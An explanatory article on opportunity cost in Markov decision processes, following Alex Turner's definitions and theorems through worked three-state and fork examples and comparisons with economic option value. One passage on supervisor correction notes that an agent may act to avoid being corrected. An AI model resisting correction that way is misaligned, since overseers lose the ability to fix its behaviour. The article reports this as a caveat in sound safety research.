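# Opportunity cost in Markov decision processes: what an agent's choice of next state gives up

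## Markov decision processes and the definition of opportunity cost

The opportunity cost of a choice is the value of what the chooser gives up by making it. The term comes from economics, and The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) ties it to scarcity, because people would not have to choose between options or forgo anything if nothing they valued were scarce. A Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical model of choice over time, has this kind of scarcity because the agent can be in only one state at a time. By moving to one state, it passes up every other state it could have moved to, and for some goals one of those may have been better. Alex Turner, a computer scientist who wrote his doctoral thesis on the side effects of AI agents, turned this observation into a formal definition because he wanted to know how pursuing one goal affects an agent's ability to pursue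 others.

### States, actions and values

At each time step in an MDP, the agent observes its current state, takes one of the actions available there, receives a reward and moves to a next state. Puterman and Chan (2022), in *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a retailer's inventory software, which checks the stock level every midnight (the state) and decides how many units to order (the action). They point out that the system can occupy only one state at a time and the decision maker can take only one action at a time. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend on the past only through the current state and action, so the software can ignore last month's stock levels once it has tonight's.

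T(s, a) is the probability distribution over next states when the agent takes action a in state s. The transitions are deterministic if taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state. If customers buy unpredictable amounts during the day, the same order can lead to different stock levels the following midnight, so the transitions are stochastic. Puterman and Chan let the reward depend on the state, the action and sometimes the next state. Turner uses a simpler reward function R that depends only on the state, and the agent collects R(s) whenever it is in s.

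The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast rewards lose value with delay. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives in ten steps is worth about 0.35 now. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. At least one fixed, deterministic policy is always optimal, so an agent can't do better by acting differently on its second visit to a state than on its first.

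The optimal value V\*_R(s) is the largest expected discounted reward that any policy can obtain from s when the reward function is R. Turner also calls it attainable utility. The optimal action value Q\*_R(s, a) is what the agent obtains if it takes action a first, however bad a may be, and acts optimally for R afterwards. Two equations connect them:

Q\*_R(s, a) = R(s) + γ · E[V\*_R(s′)], where the next state s′ follows the distribution T(s, a)

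V\*_R(s) = the maximum of Q\*_R(s, a) over all actions a

Together they make up the Bellman equation, which reduces a problem about an endless future to a comparison between next states. R(s) doesn't depend on the action, so the best action is the one that leads to the highest expected V\*.

The same value can also be calculated from a tally of visits, which is more useful for thinking about many goals at once. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, follow a policy from a starting state and count the visits to each state, weighting a visit at time t by γᵗ. The result is a vector f, the visit distribution, with one entry per state. (Turner calls such a vector a possibility in his online posts.) Suppose a policy takes the agent from x to y to z, where it stays forever. The entries are 1 for x, γ for y and γ²/(1 − γ) for z. At γ = ½, they are 1, ½ and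 ½. The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 2 here, because the agent is in exactly one state at every step.

The value of the policy is then V = f · r, where r lists the reward of each state. If x, y and z have rewards of 0, 2 and 6, the value is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4. Adding up the discounted rewards in order of arrival also gives 4, since the dot product only groups the same rewards by state. The optimal value V\*_R(s) is the largest f · r over all the visit distributions f that the agent can produce from s.

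### An environment without a goal

In the product f · r, the vector f depends on the transitions, the discount rate and the policy, while r depends only on the goal. We can therefore remove the reward function and study what remains, which Turner and colleagues call a rewardless MDP. The retailer's suppliers and customers behave the same way whether the manager wants profit or wants to empty the building before a move. The same visit distributions are available from tonight's stock level in either case, and the goal affects only which one the manager picks. By letting r range over every possible vector, we can study what a state is useful for without first specifying the agent or its goal.

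Describing an environment this way loses little information. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves that in a deterministic MDP the optimal values for all goals are enough to reconstruct the transitions. Take the goal that gives reward 1 in some state s and 0 everywhere else. If the optimal value of s is 1, the agent can never return to s after leaving it, and if the value is higher, it can. Any other state that leads to s in one step has γ times the value of s, a state two steps away has γ² times that value, and so on. Repeating this with each state as the target recovers all the transitions, so the method needs only one value function per state.

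The result fails when transitions are stochastic. In Turner's counterexample, the agent can move to either of two states with certainty, or take a third action that leads to one with probability p and to the other with probability 1 − p. No goal makes the third action strictly better than both of the certain ones, so it never raises an optimal value. One therefore cannot determine p, or even whether the third action is available, from the optimal values alone.

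### Turner's definition

The definition of opportunity cost started out on the forum LessWrong, where Turner posts as TurnTrout. TurnTrout (2019), in *Reframing Impact*, is a sequence of posts about what makes an event matter to an agent, and one of them, "Attainable Utility Landscape", has a technical appendix on opportunity cost. The appendix describes the idea in words and adds a theorem, that opportunity cost exists in exactly those environments where the agent has some real choice. The formal definition is in a comment below the post. A reader had brought up the complete graph, in which every state leads directly to every other, apparently as a candidate for a world free of opportunity cost, and Turner replied that even there the cost exists. His condition is this:

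Opportunity cost exists at a state s if s has child states s₁ and s₂ with V\*_R(s₁) ≠ V\*_R(s₂) for some reward function R.

A child state is a state that the agent can enter in a single step. A state has opportunity cost if at least one possible reward function R gives two of its child states, s₁ and s₂, different optimal values. R does not have to be the agent's goal, or a goal that anyone has ever held, so a state can have opportunity cost even if the agent is indifferent between its child states. This condition determines whether there is an opportunity cost, but not how large it is. Measuring its size requires fixing a reward function and taking the difference between V\*_R(s₁) and V\*_R(s₂), called the value gap, which varies with the reward function.

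The post deals with deterministic environments, and its wording needs adjusting for stochastic ones. Suppose a state has a single action, which leads to s₁ or s₂ on the toss of a coin. Both are successors, and some goal surely values them differently, so the condition is met even though the agent has no choice to make. The natural fix is to compare actions by the expected optimal value of the next state. A lemma in Turner's thesis fits this version. According to the lemma, if two distributions over next states differ, their expected optimal values differ for almost every reward function, meaning that a reward function drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of making them equal.

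### Three meanings of one term

"Opportunity cost" has more than one meaning in writing about MDPs, and a small example helps distinguish them. An agent in state s, where the reward is 0, can move to B or to C. For the agent's own goal R, the optimal value is 10 at B and 8 at C. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, moving to B is worth 9 from s, and moving to C is worth 7.2.

Turner's existence condition holds at s because the two states have different values, 10 and 8. It would still hold if the agent's own goal valued both states at 10, as long as some other goal valued them differently.

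In economics, opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative given up. In the preface to Econlib's *Cost and Choice*, the economist James Buchanan explains that the opportunity cost of reading the preface is the value the reader places on the most attractive other thing they could be doing. By this measure, the opportunity cost of moving to B is 8, or 7.2 after discounting, and that of moving to C is 10, or 9 after discounting. Adding an option D worth 5 would leave the opportunity cost of choosing B at 8, because the agent could never have gone to both C and D. Even the best choice has an opportunity cost in this sense, often a large one.

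Buchanan adds that the value of the rejected option must remain speculative. A reader who has started on the preface can no longer find out what the alternative was worth. Econlib's *cost and the agony of choice* explains that for Buchanan, cost is the chooser's own estimate of the enjoyment forgone, which a sum of money captures only under the assumptions of textbook theory. Bharat (2020), in *Opportunity cost*, ranks the concept with scarcity and incentives among the most important in economics, but finds that it still needs clarification and a proper method of calculation. An MDP with known transitions avoids Buchanan's difficulty because V\* has a definite value even at states the agent never visits. The difficulty returns when the agent has to learn those values from experience.

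The net loss is V\*_R(s) − Q\*_R(s, a), the amount by which an action falls short of the best one. For the agent's own goal, moving to B has a net loss of zero and moving to C has a net loss of 9 − 7.2 = 1.8. An agent that acts optimally never incurs a net loss on its own goal, but it may on other goals. Suppose a second reward function R′ is also 0 at s, and that under it B is worth 3 and C is worth 7. The move to B, which was optimal for R, has a net loss of 0.9 × (7 − 3) = 3.6 for R′. Net loss is therefore the figure to use for measuring how an agent's conduct affects goals other than its own. The economist's quantity is unsuitable because, under R′, it would still be 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 for the move to C, even though no better move was available.

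For any single goal, the net loss is the value of the best alternative minus the value of the chosen action, or zero if the best alternative is worth no more than the chosen action.

Operations research calculates opportunity cost differently, but its definition is consistent with the others. Fleckenstein, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *From approximation error to optimality gap*, study delivery firms that accept or reject each customer request as it arrives. They define the opportunity cost of accepting as the value of the firm's position after a rejection minus the value of its position after an acceptance. Suppose these values are 10 and 8. The opportunity cost is then 2, a value gap in the terms used above, and the firm should accept any request that pays more than 2. If a request pays 5, accepting it brings in 5 + 8 = 13. Buchanan would put the cost of accepting at 10, the full value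 of rejecting the request, and compare it with 13, whereas Fleckenstein and colleagues put it at 2 and compare it with 5. The surplus is 3 either way. They also distinguish opportunity cost from what they call single decision regret, which is the net loss from a decision. Accepting this request has a regret of zero, though its opportunity cost is still 2, and rejecting it has a regret of 3.

### One goal up, another down

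The appendix to Turner's post describes opportunity cost as an action making the agent "more able to achieve one goal but less able to achieve another". The post is about how events change the whole set of attainable utilities, so Turner focuses on the tradeoff between goals. For example, hiking five miles from an airport serves the goal of hiking but sets back the goal of staying close to an airport.

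Read literally, the description is stronger than the definition. It requires two goals that move in opposite directions, while the definition requires only one goal and an inequality. In the earlier example, B and C are worth 10 and 8 for the goal R. If they are worth 7 and 3 for another goal R″, opportunity cost exists at s, but there is no trade-off between R and R″ because B is better for both. "More able" is also ambiguous, since it could compare the agent's new position with its position before the move or with the position a different move would have led to. The definition makes the second comparison, between successors.

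If every reward function counts as a goal, the description matches the definition. One such goal gives a reward of 1 in C and 0 elsewhere. Under this goal, C is always more valuable than B, because an agent in B is at least one step away from its first reward. So whenever B is more valuable than C under one goal, C is more valuable than B under another. Turner and colleagues describe a less trivial environment, where swapping the rewards of certain states turns every goal that makes one particular state more valuable than another into a goal that makes it less valuable.

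But perhaps nobody has any reason to care about a goal like "be in C", and with a shorter list of goals the trade-off can disappear, because a single move can improve the agent's prospects for every goal on the list or worsen them all. This matters for methods such as Turner's attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue a chosen set of auxiliary goals.

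## A three-state world in which every move can be undone

Turner illustrates opportunity cost with a world of three states: black, purple and green. From black, the agent must move to purple or green. From purple or green, it can stay where it is or go back to black, so it must pass through black to get from one to the other. The agent can undo any move on the next step, yet opportunity cost exists at all three states.

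Turner explains that an agent that has gone to green needs longer to reach purple. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 at purple and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. An agent at purple stays there and collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Black is one step from purple, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Green is two steps away, so it is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

The successors of black are purple and green, so the value gap at black is 10 − 8.1 = 1.9. For any discount rate it is

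V\*(purple) − V\*(green) = (1 − γ²)/(1 − γ) = 1 + γ

Each of the two terms is a reward that an agent at green misses. An agent at purple collects one reward now and another on the next step, while an agent at green spends both steps travelling. After that, both collect the same rewards. An agent that chooses green from black misses the same two rewards, but each comes one step later, so its net loss is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. The agent can undo the move by going back to black, but this doesn't recover the rewards it missed through the delay.

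For a goal that rewards only green, the values are reversed. Moving from black to green therefore raises the value for the green goal from 9 to 10 and lowers the value for the purple goal from 9 to 8.1. This fits Turner's description of being more able to achieve one goal and less able to achieve another, whether we compare green with black or with purple.

Suppose the goal rewards only black. The agent can't stay at black, so it collects a reward every second step, and black is worth 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26. Purple and green are each worth 0.9 times that, about 4.74, so it doesn't matter which way the agent goes from black. At purple, where the agent can stay or go back to black, the gap is about 0.53.

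### Opportunity cost and having a choice

Turner's theorem is that opportunity cost exists somewhere in a deterministic environment if and only if some state has more than one possibility, or visit distribution. Black has four. The agent can go to purple and stay, or shuttle between black and purple for ever, and it can do either of these with green instead. The post gives no proof, but a short one is available for any γ strictly between 0 and 1. (At γ = 0 the tally of visits contains only the starting state, so every state has a single possibility and the theorem fails.)

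If a goal gives a reward of 1 at state x and 0 elsewhere, then V\*(y) is at most γV\*(x) for any other state y, because the agent needs at least one step to get from y to x, if it can get there at all. Since V\*(x) is at least 1, it exceeds V\*(y) by at least 1 − γ. Any two distinct states therefore have different optimal values under some goal, so a state in a deterministic world has opportunity cost exactly when it has two or more successors.

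Now suppose opportunity cost exists at s, so that V\*_R(s₁) is greater than V\*_R(s₂) for two successors and some reward function R. The best policy from s has value at least R(s) + γV\*_R(s₁). A policy that first moves to s₂ has value at most R(s) + γV\*_R(s₂), which is less. A policy's value is f · r, and r is the same for both policies, so their visit distributions f must differ, and s has more than one possibility.

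For the converse, suppose s has two possibilities. The policies that produce them must send the agent along different paths, because identical paths give identical tallies. Let u be the last state the paths share before they first split, with one path going from u to x and the other to y. Under the goal that rewards only x, V\*(x) is greater than V\*(y) by the key step, so opportunity cost exists at u.

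The state u need not be s. If we add to Turner's world a grey state whose only exit leads to black, the agent has four possibilities from grey, one for each of the four from black. But grey has a single successor and so no opportunity cost. This is why the theorem is about the environment as a whole. In a world with no opportunity cost anywhere, which Turner calls trivial, every state has exactly one exit, so the agent follows a fixed path into a loop whatever its policy.

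### Choice and chance

Turner's world also shows how far the child-state definition can go wrong when transitions are stochastic. Replace the two actions at black with a single one that leads to purple or green on the toss of a fair coin, and keep the goal that rewards purple. Purple is still worth 10. The value of black now solves

V\*(black) = 0.9 × (½ × 10 + ½ × 0.9 × V\*(black))

which gives about 7.56 for black and 6.81 for green. The gap between purple and green has grown from 1.9 to 3.19, although the agent at black no longer has anything to decide.

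The theorem also fails. Suppose purple and green also have only one action each, which returns the agent to black. There is then only one policy, so every state has exactly one possibility, but black's successors still differ in value for some goals.

Both problems disappear when one compares actions instead of child states. Opportunity cost then exists at s if there are two actions a and b such that, for some reward function R,

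E[V\*_R(s′)] under T(s, a) ≠ E[V\*_R(s′)] under T(s, b)

In a deterministic world each action has one successor, so this agrees with Turner's definition. In a stochastic world, the condition holds exactly when a and b lead to different distributions over next states. This equivalence follows from the lemma in Turner's thesis about expected optimal values, but it can also be proved directly by adapting a construction from Batra (2026), *From Optimal Actions to World Models*. Batra asks how much one could infer about an MDP's transition probabilities from its optimal actions alone. To study this, Batra chooses any number v(s) for each state and finds rewards that make those numbers the optimal values.

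Batra's rewards depend on the action as well as the state. For rewards that depend only on the state, the recipe becomes

R(s) = v(s) − γ · max over a of E[v(s′)]

With these rewards, v satisfies the Bellman equation, which has only one solution, so V\*_R = v. If a and b lead to different distributions, they reach some state z with different probabilities. When v is 1 at z and 0 everywhere else, the expected values of v under a and b are those two probabilities.

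The theorem now also holds when transitions are random. If all the actions at each state lead to the same distribution over next states, every policy has the same effect and every state has one possibility. If two actions at some state lead to different distributions, some goal gives them different values, and that state has more than one possibility by the argument from the deterministic case.

When the cost is measured over actions, it also shrinks as the actions become more alike. Suppose one action at black leads to purple with probability 0.6 and to green with probability 0.4, and the other has these probabilities reversed. For the purple goal, the values of purple and green differ by about 2.81, but switching actions moves only 0.2 of the probability from one state to the other, so the actions' expected values differ by about 0.56.

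Batra notes that a lottery at a state where the agent has no choice can still affect decisions elsewhere. Suppose the agent receives a reward of g for each step in green and 1 for each step in purple. If it can choose its direction at black, leaving green for purple is worthwhile whenever g is below 0.9. If a coin decides at black, the agent may land back in green. This changes the opportunity cost of the choice at green, and leaving is worthwhile only when g is below about 0.82.

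### Every state one step away

The reader who raised the complete graph was asking, in effect, whether perfect mobility would abolish opportunity cost. To find out, let every state in the three-state world lead directly to every state, itself included. If M is the highest reward available, an agent anywhere can move to the state that pays M and stay there, so

V\*(x) = R(x) + γM/(1 − γ)

Only R(x) depends on where the agent is, so the values of any two states x and y differ by R(x) − R(y), whatever the discount rate. For the purple goal, the values are 10 at purple and 9 at both of the others. The gap has fallen from 1.9 to 1 because an agent in the wrong place now misses one reward instead of two. The gap can't fall to zero for every goal, since some goals reward x and y differently.

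Turner claims that the cost exists in every complete graph with more than one state, which is true if the agent can stay put or if there are at least three states. A complete graph, as usually defined, has no self-loops, so with two states the agent can only move back and forth and has no choice to make.

Having more possibilities doesn't necessarily make the opportunity cost larger. Turner proves a formula for the number of possibilities in a complete graph, a world in which every state leads to every state. With three states, it gives 11 possibilities from each state. Only three of them are the single best course for some goal, and each of those goes straight to one state and stays there. In the original world, black has four possibilities, and each is the single best course for some goal. The complete graph has more possibilities but smaller opportunity costs, because the cost depends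 on how fast the agent can get from the worse state to the better one.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, turn this into a general bound. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that an agent at either of two states can reach the other with certainty in at most k steps. From the worse state y it can travel to the better state x, at worst collecting nothing on the way, so V\*(y) is at least γᵏV\*(x). No state is worth more than 1/(1 − γ), and therefore

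|V\*(x) − V\*(y)| ≤ (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ) = 1 + γ + … + γᵏ⁻¹

The right-hand side is the discounted sum of k missed rewards, each of the largest possible size. For k = 2 it equals 1 + γ, the gap between purple and green in Turner's world, so no tighter bound in terms of k holds for every environment. At γ = 0.9 the bound is 6.5 for states ten steps apart and approaches 10 as the distance grows.

If rewards lie between b and c instead, the bound is c − b times as large, so states that can reach each other in one step differ in value by at most the range of the rewards. Turner proves a version for the average gap over many goals, and shows that this average is strictly below c − b when the goals come from a continuous distribution. For example, in the complete graph with self-loops, if each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the average gap between two states is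 ⅓. Turner uses the result to argue that a penalty on changes in attainable utility is small for ordinary movement.

The bound applies only when arrival is certain. If a coin flip determines where the agent goes from black, an agent leaving green may still reach purple in two steps, but it isn't certain to. The bound therefore doesn't apply in that world, where the gap is 3.19, well above 1.9.

### An infinitely farsighted agent

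Turner adds that opportunity cost depends on γ being below 1. He writes that an infinitely farsighted agent could in a sense be in "more than one place at the same time", an interpretation he credits to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. The three-state world is simple enough to test this. The table shows the values for the purple goal as the agent becomes more patient. Normalised values are multiplied by 1 − γ so that they don't grow without limit.

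| γ | Value of purple | Gap between purple and green | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.99 | 0.0199 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1.999 | 0.001999 |

As γ approaches 1, the gap, 1 + γ, grows towards 2, while the normalised gap, 1 − γ², shrinks towards 0. The gap grows because a patient agent hardly discounts the two missed rewards. The normalised gap shrinks because those same two rewards make up an ever smaller part of a very long future.

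In the theory of average-reward MDPs, these two quantities are called gain and bias. The gain of a state is the long-run average reward per step from there, and the bias is how far ahead or behind in total reward the agent ends up because it started there. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) separates policies that achieve the best gain from those that also achieve the best bias. For the purple goal, all three states have an optimal gain of 1, but the optimal bias of purple is 2 higher than that of green. Whether Shah's interpretation is right therefore depends on what "infinitely farsighted" means. An agent that cares only about the long-run average could stay at green for a million steps before leaving for purple without lowering that average. But an agent that compares undiscounted running totals is still two rewards worse off starting at green than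 at purple.

For agents with γ below 1, the loss from a detour depends on its length relative to how far ahead the agent looks. If an agent must travel k steps to reach a state where it collects the full reward for ever, the normalised gap in value between the two states is 1 − γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, where rewards from roughly the next hundred steps dominate, the agent loses 2 per cent of the attainable value with a detour of two steps and 63 per cent with a detour of a hundred. In a large enough world, an agent that can undo every move could still lose most of the attainable value.

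The phrase about being in more than one place is also misleading because, when γ reaches 1, it still matters how the agent divides its time, even though it no longer matters which state it enters next. An agent that stays at purple forever averages zero reward for the green goal in the long run. Turner gives an example with two states and two goals, each of which rewards a different state. He measures a policy's loss on a goal as a share of the difference between the best and worst possible results for that goal. At γ = 1, a policy that alternates between the two states loses half of that difference for each goal, and no policy has a smaller worst-case loss.

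The equality between states does carry over to larger worlds. Turner proves that if an MDP is communicating, meaning that every state can reach every other with positive probability, then at γ = 1 all its states have the same normalised value for every reward function. Suppose the agent is at s and would rather be at s′. Because the number of states is finite, there is a fixed number of steps within which the agent can reach s′ from any state with at least some positive probability p. If it fails, it can try again, and the chance of n failures in a row is at most (1 − p)ⁿ, which tends to zero. The agent therefore eventually reaches s′ with probability 1, and the delay doesn't affect the long-run average. So s is worth at least as much as s′, and the same argument in the other direction makes them equal.

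Turner applies this to an agent that starts with the wrong policy. Suppose a supervisor can replace the policy with any other after t steps, and the agent can then return to its starting state within k steps. Whatever the supervisor's goal, the fraction of value lost is at most 1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ. If the agent moves from black to green, and a supervisor who wants it at purple replaces the policy after that move, t and k are both 1. The bound is then 0.19, which equals the actual loss of 1.71 out of 9. In a communicating MDP at γ = 1, the loss is zero whatever the agent did before the correction. Turner calls the assumption of perfect correction optimistic because an agent may act to avoid being corrected.

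Turner's proof covers only communicating MDPs, but the equality also holds in weakly communicating MDPs, a somewhat wider class. *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines these as MDPs with one group of states that can all reach each other and that the agent can't leave, while all other states are transient, meaning that under every policy the agent eventually leaves them for good. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for MDPs via Anchoring* (2025) cites Puterman's textbook for the result that the optimal long-run average is the same from every state in such an MDP. Turner's world with the grey state added is weakly communicating but not communicating, because the agent can never return to grey. Passing through grey once doesn't affect the average.

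The equality does not extend beyond this class. Suppose the agent can wait at grey for as long as it likes before moving to black. Under a goal that rewards only grey, the optimal average reward is 1 from grey and 0 from every other state, so the agent gives up all of that reward when it first moves to black, even at γ = 1.

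## A fork with no way back

In the three-state world, the agent loses at most two rewards from a single wrong move, because it can turn round. Here, the agent starts in a state with a reward of 0 and must move to P or G, where it stays for ever. If the goal gives a reward of 1 at P and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 0.9, then P is worth 10 and G is worth 0. The value gap at the start is therefore 10, compared with 1.9 in the three-state world. Moving to G has a net loss of 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is everything the agent could have obtained.

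Patience doesn't reduce this loss. The gap is 1/(1 − γ) for any discount rate, so the normalised gap is always 1. In the three-state world, the normalised gap shrank towards 0 as γ approached 1 because the agent missed only two rewards. Here, an agent at G misses a reward at every step, so its loss grows as fast as the value of P. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward still gets 1 per step at P and 0 at G. Neither P nor G can reach any other state, so the fork is not a communicating MDP and its states need not be equally good at γ = 1.

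With rewards between 0 and 1, no gap can be larger than 1/(1 − γ). The earlier bound for states k steps apart approaches this value as k grows, so P and G are in effect infinitely far apart. If their rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, they differ by ⅓ on average, so the average value gap at γ = 0.9 is 3.33, compared with ⅓ for the same reward distribution in the complete graph with self-loops.

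### Waiting to find out

So far the agent has known its goal. Suppose instead that it knows only that the rewards of P and G are independent and uniform on [0, 1], and that it will learn both rewards after one step, wherever it is. Suppose also that it can stay at the start, for a reward of 0, instead of choosing immediately.

If it commits now, it has no reason to prefer either state. It enters one of them at the next step and collects an average reward of ½ from then on:

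γ/(1 − γ) × ½ = 9 × ½ = 4.5

If it waits, it enters a step later but can pick the better state. The probability that both rewards are below x is x², which makes the average of the larger reward ⅔. Waiting is therefore worth

γ²/(1 − γ) × ⅔ = 8.1 × ⅔ = 5.4

Waiting is better when γ × ⅔ is greater than ½, that is, when γ is above ¾. A less patient agent does better to commit immediately. An agent that knew the rewards from the beginning would go straight to the better state and obtain 9 × ⅔ = 6 on average. Committing blindly yields 1.5 less than this, and waiting yields 0.6 less.

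These shortfalls are average net losses. If the agent goes to P and G is better, its net loss is 9 times the difference between the two rewards. If P is better, the net loss is zero. The average over all the goals the agent might have is 1.5. An agent that doesn't know its goal can't avoid net losses altogether, but it can choose the action with the smallest average net loss.

According to an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, a delay of this kind has value only when there is irreversibility, uncertainty and an opportunity to learn. In the fork, an agent that learns nothing by waiting still has to guess, so waiting is worth 8.1 × ½ = 4.05, less than the 4.5 from committing. Without uncertainty, the agent already knows which state is better, and waiting only delays the rewards.

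If the agent could return to the start from P or G, moving to P at once would be worth about 5.59, more than the 5.4 from waiting. The agent would collect ½ on average at the first step, then either stay at P or, if G is sufficiently better, make the two-step trip there. Moving at once would be better than waiting at every discount rate between 0 and 1, so waiting is better only if the agent cannot return.

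### The lost option as a cost

Economists worked out this argument about land use in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, quote a complaint that studies of pollution damage had treated a matter of probability as certain. In their model, which Claude Henry also arrived at in 1974, someone must decide in each of two periods whether to preserve a tract of land or develop it. Development is permanent, and the benefits of each use become clear only at the start of the second period.

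*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares two ways of deciding. A planner who preserves the land now and decides later can expect the average of the larger benefit, E[max]. A planner who decides now, using averages in place of the uncertain benefits, can expect only the larger of the averages, max E. Fisher says that cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have long made this substitution. By Jensen's inequality, E[max] is never smaller than max E. In the fork, E[max] is ⅔ and max E is ½. Environmental economists call the difference, suitably discounted, quasi-option value. It doesn't depend on risk aversion, since the planner cares only about averages.

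The same idea appears in the theory of investment. Dixit and Pindyck (1994), in *Investment under uncertainty*, emphasise the option value of waiting for better information. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates it with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50 with equal probability and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the expected revenue has a present value of $1,100, so building now yields an expected profit of $300. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has risen, its expected profit has a present value of $386.

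Pindyck calls the $386 an opportunity cost of investing now. Including it brings the factory's full cost to $800 + $386 = $1,186, which is more than the $1,100 it is worth, so the firm should wait. This is opportunity cost in Buchanan's sense, the full value of the best alternative. Building at once yields $1,100 − $800 = $300, so the net loss from not waiting is $386 − $300 = $86. In the waiting fork, the opportunity cost is 5.4 and the net loss is 0.9. The counterpart to the threshold at γ = ¾ is a factory price of $642. Below that price, the firm should build now, because the first-year revenue it would miss by waiting is worth more than the chance to back out.

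If the firm could only invest today or never, the standard rule would apply and it should build. The cost that Pindyck describes arises only when the agent could also have made the irreversible decision later. The terminal fork without a waiting action therefore has no option value, although the agent still gives up P by going to G, and that opportunity cost is as large as it can be.

The environmental and financial versions of option value are different quantities. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes quasi-option value, which is the value of learning given that one preserves, from the Dixit–Pindyck value, which is the net value of preserving. In the waiting fork, learning raises the value of waiting from 4.05 to 5.4, so the quasi-option value is 1.35. But an agent that expected to learn nothing would have committed, for 4.5, so the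 ability to postpone the decision is worth only 0.9. The fork is therefore a counterexample to Fisher's argument that the two versions are formally equivalent. Fisher gets the same expression for both by cancelling terms that are equal only if the decision maker would wait even without learning.

| γ | Commit now | Wait and learn | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0 |
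| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 49.5 | 65.34 | 16.34 | 15.84 |

When both values are positive, they differ by γ/2, the average reward that the agent misses by entering a step late. Below γ = ¾, information still has value to an agent that waits, but not enough to justify waiting. The Dixit–Pindyck value is more useful for deciding what to do, because it is positive exactly when waiting is the better choice.

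At the fork, the agent's choice is all or nothing. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when the land can be partly developed. The results for the fork may therefore not carry over to decisions that an agent can take by degrees.

### Measuring loss as a share of what was attainable

The gap of 10 between P and G is hard to interpret on its own. If the goal gave a reward of 10 at P instead of 1, the gap would be 100, but the agent would behave the same way. It therefore makes little sense to compare losses across goals, or to take the worst case over them, without first accounting for the scale of their rewards.

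Dividing the loss by the optimal value removes the effect of multiplying all the rewards, but not that of adding to them. In the original fork, an agent that goes to G loses 9 out of 9. Add 1 to the reward of every state, and every policy gains 10. The agent now loses 9 out of 19, or 47 per cent, after a change that makes no difference to which policies are better than others. Turner instead defines the proportional regret of a policy π as

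(V\*_R(s) − V^π_R(s)) / (V\*_R(s) − V^min_R(s))

where V^π is the value the policy obtains and V^min is the value of the worst policy for the goal. The constant cancels, top and bottom, and the regret of going to G is 1 in both versions. Proportional regret always lies between 0 and 1, and Turner sets it to 0 if all policies are equally good.

With this measure he proves that if an agent doesn't know whether its goal is R or the reverse, −R, no fixed policy can guarantee losing less than half the attainable value. The best policy for R is the worst for −R, so a policy that loses a share x of the attainable value under R loses 1 − x under −R. At least one of these shares must be ½ or more. The same holds if the reverse goal is −mR + b, with m positive, because rescaling a goal or adding a constant doesn't affect the regret. In the fork, going to P loses nothing under a goal that rewards P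 and everything under the reverse goal, while tossing a coin loses half on average under either goal.

Turner also shows that the theorem applies if every reward function with values between some a and b is possible, provided the starting state has more than one possibility. His theorem on the existence of opportunity cost has the same condition. So whenever the agent has any real choice ahead of it, complete ignorance of the goal puts at least half of the attainable value at risk. How much this matters in practice depends on how plausible the reverse goals are. A designer who is unsure how much people value an intact vase, but is sure that nobody wants it smashed, can rule out many of the reverse goals.

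The theorem is about policies that never change. The earlier bound shows how much correction can help. It is 1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ for an agent that a supervisor redirects after t steps and that can return to the start within k more. The proof of this bound compares that agent with one that makes the full detour. C is the discounted reward the detouring agent collects during the t + k steps of going out and coming back, V\* is the optimal value at the start, and V^min is the worst value there.

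- An agent that returns to the start and then acts optimally obtains C + γᵗ⁺ᵏV\*. The redirected agent does at least as well, because returning is only one of the things it could do.
- An agent that repeated the detour for ever would obtain C/(1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ). The worst policy does no better than this, so V^min is at most C/(1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ).

By the first point, the loss is at most (1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ)V\* − C. By the second point, C is at least (1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ)V^min, so the loss is at most (1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ)(V\* − V^min). Dividing by V\* − V^min gives the bound.

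In the terminal fork, the agent can't return to the start after its first move, so there is no value of k to put into the formula. As k grows without limit, the bound approaches 1, and the loss in the fork is exactly 1. If the agent has gone to G, a supervisor who wants it at P can replace its policy as often as they like without getting it there. This is true even at γ = 1, where an agent in a communicating MDP would lose nothing.

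Adding the waiting action makes the bound hold again. An agent that is still at the start after one step has t = 1 and k = 0, so it loses at most a fraction 1 − γ of the value it could have obtained, or 10 per cent at γ = 0.9. It loses exactly this much when the goal rewards only P, obtaining 8.1 out of 9. By this worst-case measure, waiting one step is better than going straight to P or to G at every discount rate above 0, even below ¾, where committing has the higher average value.

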